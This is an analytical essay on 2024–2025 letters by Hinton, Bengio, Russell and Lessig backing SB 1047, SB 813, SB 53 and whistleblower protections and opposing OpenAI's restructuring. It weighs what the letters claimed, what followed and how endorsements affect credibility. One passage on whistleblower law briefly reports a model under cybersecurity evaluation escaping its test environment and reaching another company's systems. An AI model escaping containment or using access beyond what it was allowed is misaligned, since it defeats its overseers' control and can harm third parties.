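# Eminent scientists' letters for AI bills and against OpenAI's restructuring, 2024–2025: what they asked, what followed, and what they did to the signatories' credibility

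## From general warnings to named bills and companies

In 2024 and 2025, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig began to support particular bills and oppose a particular company's plans. All four wrote to California's leaders in favour of SB 1047, a state bill on the safety of frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time. Bengio, Hinton and Russell backed employees of AI companies who wanted the freedom to speak publicly about danger. Hinton, Russell and Lessig asked two state attorneys general to stop OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, from removing its business from a nonprofit's control. Until then, the three scientists had mainly warned the public about AI risk in general terms. People disagree about whether taking sides on legislation and corporate control made their warnings more or less persuasive.

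Two general warnings came first, and neither backed a particular bill or legal action. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that gathered 31,810 signatures, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly, and it called for new regulators, audits and liability for harm. Bengio signed, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, published by Mila, the Quebec research institute he founded. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* said in a single sentence that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers wanted to open up discussion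 and to show experts who took the gravest risks seriously how many others did too. More than 350 people had signed by the day of release, including Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*.

A person could therefore sign the sentence and still oppose any given law. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed it in 2023. In September 2024, when SB 1047 had passed the legislature and was awaiting the governor's decision, OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that it would slow innovation, while Hinton signed a statement supporting it, as Axios reported in *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). The CAIS Action Fund, the sister organisation of the group behind the sentence, co-sponsored the bill, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety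 Newsletter #40*.

### The three scientists and the lawyer

Hinton is an emeritus professor of computer science at the University of Toronto and a former Google researcher. Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yann LeCun, later Meta's chief AI scientist, for their work on deep learning, the training of the many-layered neural networks used in today's AI systems. LeCun did not sign the 2023 sentence, as DW noted in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) described Hinton and Bengio as the two most cited computer scientists in the world.

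Hinton signed the SB 1047 letter as a Turing Award winner, two months before he won the Nobel Prize in Physics in October 2024. By December, when he and Russell supplied statements supporting a court brief against OpenAI's plans, the youth-led advocacy group Encode (2024) could present him as a Nobel laureate.

Russell is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, where he directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI. He has won neither prize, and his standing rests largely on *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook, which he wrote with Peter Norvig.

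Lessig is not a computer scientist. He teaches at Harvard Law School, founded Creative Commons, the organisation behind a widely used set of free copyright licences, and is a founding figure of internet law, according to TIME's report on the SB 1047 letter. He belongs in the group because the argument after 2023 depended on legal drafting: what a developer owes the public, what protection a whistleblower gets, and what the directors of a charity may give away. He also acted as counsel in April 2025, when he filed a motion for twelve former OpenAI employees who wanted a federal judge to hear them in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, Fortune reported. Lessig gave the scientists legal expertise and shared in their technical authority. In the SB 1047 letter, all four write "as some of the experts who understand these systems most", a description that fits the other three better than Lessig.

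### What an endorsement adds to a warning

In a warning statement, people declare that AI poses a grave risk without backing a particular bill or corporate decision. In an endorsement letter, they ask a named decision-maker to adopt, sign, reject or block a particular measure. The sentence about extinction, with its "global priority", is a warning. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) wrote an endorsement in their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*: "SB 1047 outlines the bare minimum for effective regulation of this technology." Readers need a view about what AI systems might do to judge the warning, but to judge the endorsement they also need to know what the bill's clauses would require, what makes regulation effective, and whether something weaker would be enough.

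The same letter makes more claims of this sort. The four professors told California's leaders that the bill was less restrictive than comparable rules in Europe and China, and that a threshold of $100 million in training expenses would spare all but the largest startups. They also argued that no large company would abandon the world's fifth-largest economy to escape safety tests, and that the states had an indispensable role because Congress was gridlocked and the Supreme Court was hostile to federal agencies. They may have been right on every point, but a computer scientist has much less special authority on these matters than on the behaviour of AI systems. Informed people could also disagree. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) describes SB 1047 as "arguably the strictest AI regulation", which fits poorly with "bare minimum". This passing remark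 in the paper's introduction does not refute the letter, since a bill can be stricter than others and still fall short of what the danger requires, but it shows the kind of dispute that a scientist enters by endorsing a bill.

Warnings and endorsements overlap somewhat. The pause letter made a definite demand, but of every laboratory at once. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) also addressed AI companies in general, but it belongs with the endorsements because it set out four commitments that a company could accept or refuse clause by clause. Its signatories, thirteen current and former employees, made the claims themselves. Bengio, Hinton and Russell are listed below them as endorsers, who supported the demands without claiming to have seen inside the companies.

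### The letters of 2024 and 2025

Three more texts followed in 2025, after the right-to-warn letter and the two texts on SB 1047. All four men signed a letter, published by the nonprofit Fathom (2025), for SB 813, a California bill that offered legal protections to developers who voluntarily submitted to accredited private standard-setters. Hinton, Russell and Lessig also signed a letter from the coalition Not For Private Gain (2025) against OpenAI's restructuring, the plan to turn the company's commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit. The same three later signed a list of questions to OpenAI, which Encode (2025) announced in August.

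| Date | Text | Which of the four | Addressee | Request | Signatories | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June 2024 | Right-to-warn letter | Bengio, Hinton, Russell (as endorsers) | Advanced AI companies | Let staff raise concerns about risk without retaliation | 13, plus 3 endorsers | Partial, by statute |
| 7 August 2024 | SB 1047 letter | All four | Governor Newsom and the leaders of both chambers | Support the bill | 4 | Passage, then veto |
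| 9 September 2024 | AI company employees' statement | Hinton | Public statement, with the bill before Newsom | Support SB 1047 | About 120 | Veto weeks later |
| 17 April 2025 | SB 813 letter | All four | California lawmakers | Support the bill | 21 | No 2025 enactment |
| 17 April 2025 | *Not for Private Gain* | Hinton, Russell, Lessig | Attorneys general of California and Delaware | Stop the restructuring; keep nonprofit control | 37 (35 people, 2 groups) | Completion, with concessions |
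| 4 August 2025 | OpenAI transparency letter | Hinton, Russell, Lessig | OpenAI | Answer seven questions about its plans | More than 100 | Restructuring went ahead |

Hinton signed all six. Bengio joined every early effort except the employees' statement but did not sign the April letter against OpenAI, so the four did not always act together.

The table's three outcome labels oversimplify some of these results. Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 after what Brice called an intense lobbying campaign by the technology industry (*California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, 2024). Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a law on transparency at frontier developers that also protects whistleblowers (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). The right-to-warn letter counts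 as a partial success because of those whistleblower protections. The table omits SB 53 because the scientists backed it individually. A July release from Encode (2025) carried separate statements by Hinton and Bengio, and Senator Scott Wiener's office published Russell's appeal to the governor to sign.

In New York, the RAISE Act, another frontier-model bill the scientists supported, became law on 19 December 2025, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). Axios reported in *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) that industry lobbyists had negotiated changes that brought the bill closer to SB 53, though its sponsors won stronger rules on reporting safety incidents. OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025, but only after the two attorneys general had obtained 20 concessions. In its *Statement on OpenAI's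 Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain judged the result contrary to the company's charitable mission but substantially better than the original plan.

The scientists kept issuing general warnings throughout this period. In September 2025 Hinton and Bengio supported the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree internationally on what AI must never do. A month later both signed a statement against superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at nearly every mental task. CyberScoop reported that the signatories wanted its development prohibited until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly approved. The Future of Life Institute counts 134,015 signatures. Russell, quoted by The Decoder, said that this was not a ban or a moratorium "in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety. The demand was drastic,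 but it named no bill and no official who could grant it. Because the scientists kept issuing general warnings while also endorsing specific measures, it is harder to tell which of the two changed anyone's opinion of them.

### Two hypotheses about credibility

Credibility is how far an audience trusts a person to be competent, honest and unbiased. A credibility loss is a fall in that trust, toward one scientist or scientists generally, caused by advocacy. The same letter can lower its signatories' credibility with one audience and raise it with another. The audiences that matter here are the public, decision-makers (such as legislators, governors and attorneys general) and fellow researchers.

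According to the depletion hypothesis, each endorsement uses up some of a scientist's credibility. People listen to scientists partly because they assume that scientists have no side. A scientist who backs a bill shows that they have one, and also makes claims about law and economics, where they are more likely to be wrong. People then trust the scientist's earlier technical warning less.

The commitment hypothesis holds that experts gain credibility by committing themselves to something checkable, provided that the check comes out in their favour. The phrase "a global priority" is so vague that hardly any event could prove its signatories wrong, so signing adds little to their credibility. When they back a bill, anyone can read its text and later compare what supporters and opponents predicted with what happened. Bengio and colleagues wrote that cutting out SB 1047's basic measures would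 be a mistake that would become more evident "within a year", when the next generation of AI systems arrived.

Depletion implies that members of the public who learn of an endorsement will trust the scientist less than those who have read only a warning. The drop should be largest among people who dislike the bill and should grow with repeated endorsements, so Hinton, who has signed the most, should stand to lose the most trust. Commitment implies that trust will hold steady or rise, especially once events prove the signatories right. But most people never hear of a letter to a state legislature, so neither mechanism can affect their trust. People also tend to trust those who agree with them. TIME reported polls suggesting that most Californians supported SB 1047, so the letter could have raised the signatories' standing simply because the bill was popular.

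Decision-makers are a different case, because a general warning gives a legislator nothing specific to act on. If commitment is right, officials should value experts who name a specific bill, and should consult them again on the next one. If depletion is right, the scientists' names should count for less with each letter, until officials treat them as just another lobby. When Senator Scott Wiener's office promoted SB 1047, it advertised the support of the two most cited AI researchers of all time. That is good evidence that the bill's author thought the names worth using, but it doesn't show that they changed any votes. The outcomes in the table don't measure credibility directly either, because a governor can fully believe a scientist's warning and still veto the bill over its drafting, its cost or the lobbying against it.

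Fellow researchers can check the technical claims and know where a colleague's expertise ends. The depletion account predicts that they will resent the overreach and start to discount the signatories' scientific judgements, and that the field will split into camps. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, opposed SB 1047. The commitment account predicts that researchers will respect colleagues who state their claims precisely enough to be proved wrong, but will judge them more harshly than other audiences would if they are wrong.

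Both hypotheses could be true, each for a different audience. Hinton's Nobel Prize also makes them harder to test on these four men. He won it in October 2024, between the SB 1047 letter and the letters on OpenAI, so any later rise in his standing may owe more to the prize than to anything he endorsed. Bengio and Russell won nothing comparable in those months, so they make a cleaner comparison.

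## The right-to-warn letter of June 2024 and what became of its demands

The right-to-warn letter, the earliest of the six texts, grew out of a dispute over OpenAI's exit agreement. On 17 May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the agreement forbade departing employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. Piper wrote that even acknowledging the agreement's existence violated it (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and then spoke out, could lose all the equity they had already earned, which was probably worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

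OpenAI backed down within a week. In a post quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, Sam Altman wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known of the clause and was embarrassed by it. On 23 May the company told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) adds that OpenAI removed the non-disparagement clause from its exit papers and released most former employees from it, except those whose agreements also barred the company from disparaging them.

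### The four demands

The letter appeared twelve days later, on 4 June, and its signatories asked every advanced AI company to make promises. The first was not to make or enforce any agreement that barred criticism of the company "for risk-related concerns", and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested pay. A company could still forbid former staff to criticise it on other subjects, such as its managers.

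The signatories also wanted a "verifiably anonymous" channel through which current and former employees could raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. An ordinary hotline does not meet this demand, because staff have to trust the company's word that nobody can identify them, and the company decides who reads the report.

A third promise, about company culture, was to let staff raise concerns about risk with the public as well as the board and regulators, provided they protected trade secrets and other intellectual property.

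The last demand, which went furthest, was that companies not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed. The signatories accepted that nobody should release such information unnecessarily, and that staff should first use an adequate anonymous channel if one existed. Until a company had such a channel, they wanted its employees to remain free to go to the public.

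A serious objection to this is that the employee would in practice judge whether the internal process was adequate and whether it had failed. Nobody can undo a mistaken disclosure, and competitors and foreign governments would read it too. OpenAI (2026) still allows current and former employees to raise concerns, but its confidentiality agreements forbid them to reveal trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures, and it cites national security as a reason. But evidence that a model is dangerous will often be confidential, and an employee who can offer only general alarm is easy to dismiss. The letter itself had this problem. Its signatories described no incident and named no dangerous system, so Platformer's headline, *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, was a fair question. They answered that confidentiality agreements kept them from saying more.

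Letting employees take a concern directly to the public would be unprecedented in the United States, according to Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*. The demand was much less radical by European standards. EU law can protect someone who goes to the press when official channels have failed to act, when the danger is imminent, or when reporting to the authorities would invite retaliation or the destruction of evidence. But this protection applies to breaches of EU law, so it could exclude warnings about a danger that no rule addresses.

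### Why existing whistleblower law was not enough

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts. California's Labor Code, for instance, bars retaliation against an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that a law has been broken. In 2024 few laws restricted what an AI developer could train or release, so an engineer who thought a new model was dangerous might have had no violation to report.

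Federal employees have broader protection. For decades they have been able to report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety even if nobody has broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues point out that this standard does not apply to private companies, and that state laws, except New York's, protect only reports of legal violations. They give the example of an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which a model under cybersecurity evaluation escaped its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had seen the risk beforehand and warned a government body.

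The public also cannot count on the companies to report such dangers themselves. Merken and Scarcella (2026) reported in the Reuters article *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that a developer that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it unless there is a data breach, harm to consumers or investors, or some sector-specific trigger. The signatories' legal argument has held up well.

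### Thirteen insiders and three outsiders

Eleven of the thirteen signatories came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names and six stayed anonymous.

| Employer | Named | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, current | 0 | 4 |
| OpenAI, former | 5 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind, current | 1 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind, former | 1 | 0 |

No current OpenAI employee signed by name. The only named signatory then working at one of these companies was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had earlier worked at Anthropic. Two former OpenAI employees also withheld their names, although the company had by then released most former staff from the ban on criticising it.

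Anonymity protected the unnamed signatories, but it also kept readers from judging who they were. Even the named signatories were little known outside their field. Bengio, Hinton and Russell endorsed the letter, lending it the reputation that the insiders lacked. Hinton, who had left Google in 2023, might have qualified as a signatory but joined the two professors as an endorser instead. Nothing in the letter indicates that the three had checked the anonymous signatories' accounts. They could vouch that the dangers were worth worrying about, but readers had to rely on the employees for information about conditions inside OpenAI.

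OpenAI neither accepted nor rejected the four demands. In a statement carried by Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*, a spokesperson said the company was proud of its safety record, agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial", and pointed to an anonymous hotline and a safety committee led by board members and safety leaders. Verma and Tiku reported in *Current and former AI employees warn of the technology's dangers* that Anthropic and Google did not immediately respond.

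### From employees' demands to legal clauses

Congress took up the contracts that summer. In July OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They alleged that the company had required staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive their legal right to whistleblower rewards. Five senators wrote to Altman on 22 July, and Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, wrote to him on 1 August. On 8 August Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan wrote to ask Altman how many reports the hotline had received, how many had reached the board, and whether the company had punished anyone who used it (U.S. Senate, 2024). By then OpenAI had told the five senators that it had voided the non-disparagement provisions for all current and former employees.

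California's legislators tried to close the legal gap with SB 1047. Its final text would have let employees tell the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner about an unreasonable risk of critical harm even if their employer was breaking no law. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. SB 53 revived the idea in a narrower form in 2025, and Senator Grassley introduced a federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act the same year.

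The table compares OpenAI's current policy (OpenAI, 2026) with California's SB 53 and a federal bill. The details of SB 53 come from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), and those of the federal bill from the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

| | OpenAI's policy, January 2026 | SB 53 | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| People covered | Employees, interns, contractors and others working for OpenAI | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
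| Dangers covered | Any good-faith concern that its AI could harm customers, third parties or society | Substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk": over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" |
| Outside recipients | Any authority entitled to receive reports | State Attorney General and federal authorities | Regulators, law enforcement and Congress |
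| Anonymous internal channel | Yes, run by the Compliance team | Compulsory for developers with revenue over $500 million | No requirement |
| Going to the public | Possible protection in the EU only | No protection | No protection |

SB 53 turned part of the letter's second demand into a legal duty. Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous way to report internally and must update them monthly on any investigation. But legislators removed contractors from the protections to meet opponents' concerns, and the law covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage critical risks. An engineer with other duties who discovers a problem may not qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blamed late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards. The headline is fair about how few people can use the protections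 but otherwise too harsh, since SB 53 does protect some reports of danger where nobody has broken a law.

The federal bill would cover more people and set a lower threshold of danger, and no contract could waive its protections. It still has weaknesses that matter to the letter's first demand. Gitau and colleagues note that the bill would stop an employer from enforcing a secrecy agreement after a protected disclosure, but would not forbid agreements that deter people from disclosing in the first place. They want a rule for AI like the SEC's, which forbids companies to impede reports to that agency. They also want the bill to mention equity explicitly. It offers victims of retaliation double back pay, but courts have not settled whether that includes unvested shares, and self-reported figures suggest that equity makes up about half of an Anthropic engineer's pay.

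Congress has been slow to act. Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 with senators from both parties, and 22 groups endorsed it that June. Legisletter's *S. 1792*, updated in June 2026, lists no action since its referral to committee. Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons then proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Senate Democrats blocked the defence bill in July over the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*. In August Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to act. Before the November 2026 midterm elections, Smulison wrote in *NWC Launches Congressional Survey on the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the original bill was "active but stalled in committee". Smulison works for the National Whistleblower Center, which helped to draft the original bill.

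State officials have moved faster. In September 2026, New York's attorney general urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a portal that accepts anonymous complaints (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026).

### What the companies changed

In October 2024, OpenAI became the first frontier developer to publish its whistleblowing policy. The three-page document had the same gap that the signatories had complained about. Under "AI safety", OpenAI (2024) listed only violations of laws, regulations or company policies, and it sent disagreements about product launches to the teams responsible for those launches. The January 2026 version covers any good-faith concern about harm, even if no one has broken a rule.

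The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders, judged OpenAI's new policy the most comprehensive at any frontier company. Its *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that OpenAI had wholly or partly met eight of AIWI's thirteen recommendations, but warned that a company policy may give employees no right they can enforce in court. OpenAI's Compliance team decides whether a safety concern reaches the board's safety committee, and the review also warned that staff who disagree with the outcome have no stated way to appeal to that committee. OpenAI promises that it cannot trace anonymous reports, but the policy provides no outside check of that promise and no independent body to receive the reports. The policy's general definition of personnel also leaves out former employees, who made up most of the letter's signatories.

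Anthropic has published a narrower policy on reporting breaches of its own safety commitments. As of January 2026, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published none, so outsiders couldn't compare their channels with what the letter demanded.

A written promise not to retaliate is also hard to test. Sayidali and colleagues cite a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Gitau and colleagues propose that the law presume retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, leaving the employer to prove otherwise.

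The demand to let people publish confidential information as a last resort has made almost no progress. OpenAI's policy lists media leaks among its examples of misconduct, and neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects someone who goes to the press.

### What the three names can have added

OpenAI withdrew its threat to vested equity before the letter appeared, so Bengio, Hinton and Russell's endorsement cannot have caused that change, which was the clearest success among the letter's demands. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement and Piper's reporting are much more likely causes. The anonymous hotline also predated the letter. OpenAI told senators that the hotline started in March 2024, and later gave the date as April.

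The scientists also barely appear in the congressional record. In the argument that precedes their questions, Warren and Trahan cited employees, former board members, the SEC complaint and press reports, but none of the three endorsers. They did quote the 2023 sentence on extinction risk, because Altman had signed it, and contrasted his words with his company's conduct. In *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Senator Chuck Grassley's office justified the federal bill by the chilling effect of severance and nondisclosure agreements, a reason that came from the employees' disclosures.

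The endorsement got the scientists into the news coverage. Axios called them pioneers, and Verma and Tiku called them "luminaries", though only in the last paragraph of their report. It may have been more useful in persuading readers who doubted that a lawful product could be dangerous enough to justify breaking a confidence. That question was close to the scientists' own expertise, and the case for legal protection depends on the answer. No study has measured whether the endorsement persuaded anyone. The scientists also risked little by giving it, because the employees supplied the factual claims and OpenAI had already apologised for the worst of its contracts.

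## What the SB 1047 letter claimed, and how the claims have held up

Bengio, Hinton and Russell had endorsed demands written by other people in the right-to-warn letter. On 7 August 2024, they and Lessig made more than a dozen claims of their own about SB 1047, whose text was public. Senator Scott Wiener amended the bill heavily eight days later, so some of these claims fit one version better than the other.

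### The bill before and after the August amendments

SB 1047 applied to "covered models". In the version the professors endorsed, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024), these were mainly models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and over $100 million of computing power at market prices. Before training one, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol setting out the tests the developer would run and the conditions for a shutdown.

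Under SB 1047, developers could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Critical harm covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. It also covered harm on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight. Developers had to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

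The table compares this text with the one that the California Legislature passed at the end of August.

| | Text on 7 August | Text as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of conduct | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" |
| Fine-tuned versions of covered models | Covered from 3 × 10²⁵ operations, whatever the cost | Same figure, but only if fine-tuning cost over $10 million |
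| Shutdown | A covered model, and modified copies the developer controls | Only models and copies the developer controls |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2028 | Yearly from 2026, with redacted reports published |
| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division | The Attorney General, with an existing agency writing the rules |
| Company's compliance statement | Under penalty of perjury | No perjury penalty |
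| Fines on developers | Up to 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | Same rates, but only after harm or an imminent threat to public safety |

*SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote for one of the bill's sponsors, presented many of the changes as responses to companies and to open-source developers, who publish models for others to download and modify. Some changes softened the bill, but others brought the audits forward by two years and required developers to publish redacted safety protocols.

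The new standard of conduct, "reasonable care", changed less than opponents had hoped. *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024) points out that tort law (the law of civil wrongs) already requires AI developers to take reasonable care not to harm others. The earlier standard, "reasonable assurance", was less familiar, and critics read it as a demand for a guarantee, although the July text expressly stated that certainty was not required.

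### "Bare minimum" and the $100 million line

Bengio and colleagues called the bill light-touch because it created no licensing regime, required no government permission before training or release, relied on companies to assess their own risks, and did not impose strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even when it is not at fault. All four points were accurate, but the letter left out the bill's annual outside audit. The omission is odd because the letter also cited Boeing as a warning of what happens when regulators let an industry police itself. Readers who noticed the tension between that warning and the praise for self-assessment would have wanted to know about the audit.

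The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) used the phrase "bare minimum" in June, before the letter did, to describe the bill's risk assessments and its ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. The phrase expresses a judgement about how much safety the public should demand, so nobody can check it against the bill's text. The signatories did not treat it as a strict minimum either. If the July bill had been the least that could work, the August version, with no dedicated regulator and no fines for violations that endangered nobody, should have been too weak to support. Yet Hinton signed another statement in its favour on 9 September. The professors could reply that the measures they cared about most, including safety testing, had survived.

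Their clearest mistake was writing that SB 1047 applied only to models costing over $100 million to train. Five days earlier, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z, 2024) had told Wiener that this was incorrect, because the bill also covered fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) regardless of cost. Under the July text, a company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations took on a developer's duties. If 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million, 3 × 10²⁵ would have cost about $30 million, and less as computing got cheaper.

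The sentence is defensible if it refers to the whole model, since somebody must have spent over $100 million on the original. But the professors used it to reassure startups, and the bill could have covered a startup that spent much less. Four days later, Wiener (2024) was more careful in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, telling Representative Zoe Lofgren that the bill also covered derivative models that someone had overhauled "at significant expense". The amendments then set the $10 million minimum.

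a16z made mistakes of its own. It argued that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law, but the duties fell on developers, and a person who made small changes was not one. It also counted at least three existing models above the fine-tuning threshold, although their makers had reached that figure in initial training, where the threshold was 10²⁶. In July the law firm Orrick (2024) found that no publicly disclosed model used enough computing power to qualify, and a RAND researcher had told TIME the same in June.

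The firm also warned that the law would soon cover many startups as technology advanced. For initial training, cheaper computing would instead have reduced the law's reach, because a training run whose cost fell below $100 million would no longer have counted. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that only the legislature could lower that sum. R Street's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), a letter from eight business and policy groups, raised a better objection. It pointed out that large customers negotiate their own cloud prices, so a developer near the threshold would have struggled to work out the "average market price" that decided whether the law applied.

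The professors did not mention a harder problem in the three scientists' own field. The original developer remained responsible for guarding against dangerous copies of its model, including copies that other people had fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The Assembly committee doubted that a developer could do this. It cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. By OpenAI's account, its models begin to change their behaviour after fine-tuning on only 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens. A developer would therefore have had to plan for modifications far larger than those that can already change a model's behaviour. The August amendments eased the problem but did not solve it. They required only reasonable care and excluded harms that the developer had not caused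 or materially enabled.

### Europe, China and sandwich shops

The professors were right that European rules go further than SB 1047. According to Chun and colleagues, the EU AI Act applies special rules to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold. Providers must register these models with the European Commission and meet a wide range of safety and security criteria. The Act also bans some uses of AI, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and regulates many "high-risk" uses that SB 1047 did not cover. China has separate rules for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, and its government wants AI to reflect "core socialist values", while SB 1047 proposed nothing similar.

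The comparison is less favourable to the professors if it covers only safety duties for the largest models. R Street's coalition wrote that some of SB 1047's mandates went beyond the EU Act, but did not name them. It most likely meant the shutdown capability and the annual outside audit, neither of which the Act prescribes for general-purpose models. *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024), an article sympathetic to the bill, also noted that the European duties for these models were not due to begin until the summer of 2025. A developer could therefore have found SB 1047 narrower than the European law but more demanding on a few points.

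The letter's most quotable claim was that AI systems capable of catastrophe faced fewer regulations than sandwich shops or hairdressers. Opponents replied that AI developers already had to obey existing laws. a16z listed federal crimes covering weapons of mass destruction, biological weapons and large-scale hacking, and Kohler and Klaus cited the duty of care in tort law. But these laws apply to hairdressers too, and hairdressers also need a licence to work, whereas no law then required an AI company to test a model before releasing it.

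AI developers did face some rules of their own, since President Biden's executive order on AI had imposed reporting requirements at the same 10²⁶ threshold. The professors gave no count of regulations, but their comparison was fair in August 2024 if it meant rules written specifically for each trade. It is now out of date because both the EU and California have rules for frontier developers.

### Would companies have left?

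NVCA's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024), from the venture capital industry's trade association, warned that the bill could stifle innovation and harm California's economy. The investment firm a16z published a prediction, in *SB 1047 what you need to know with anjney midha*, that most startups would have to move to friendlier states or countries. The professors called such claims false, arguing that the bill applied to every developer doing business in California, wherever it was based.

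The professors presented it as settled that California could enforce the law against a company that sold its models to Californians, even if it was based elsewhere. California probably could have, but a court would have had to decide. a16z had objected that no clause tied the bill to business in California, and neither version's definition of a developer mentions the state. Because courts presume that a state's laws stop at its borders, the firm inferred that a developer could escape the law by moving away.

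They also argued that no large company would give up such a big market, but that rebutted a weak version of the opponents' case. Few people expected Google to leave California completely. a16z gave the more realistic example of Apple and Meta, which had recently announced that they would withhold some AI models from the EU. A company can withhold a product, or put its next laboratory in Texas, and still do business in California.

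Wiener recalled that before California passed its data privacy law, people had predicted that companies would leave, and that those predictions had proved false. Privacy rules and safety duties impose different costs, so this is weak evidence at best. Newsom's veto left open whether SB 1047 would have driven companies out, and the lighter SB 53 cannot settle the question because it gives them less reason to leave.

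### The "science fiction" charge

The professors wrote that some AI investors had called the bill unnecessary and based on "science fiction scenarios". They conceded that the exact nature and timing of the dangers were uncertain, but were confident that the risks were "probable and significant enough" to justify safety tests. They saw a real possibility that some catastrophic risks would emerge within years. They also argued that if the risks were fiction, as the investors claimed, companies should not mind being accountable for preventing them.

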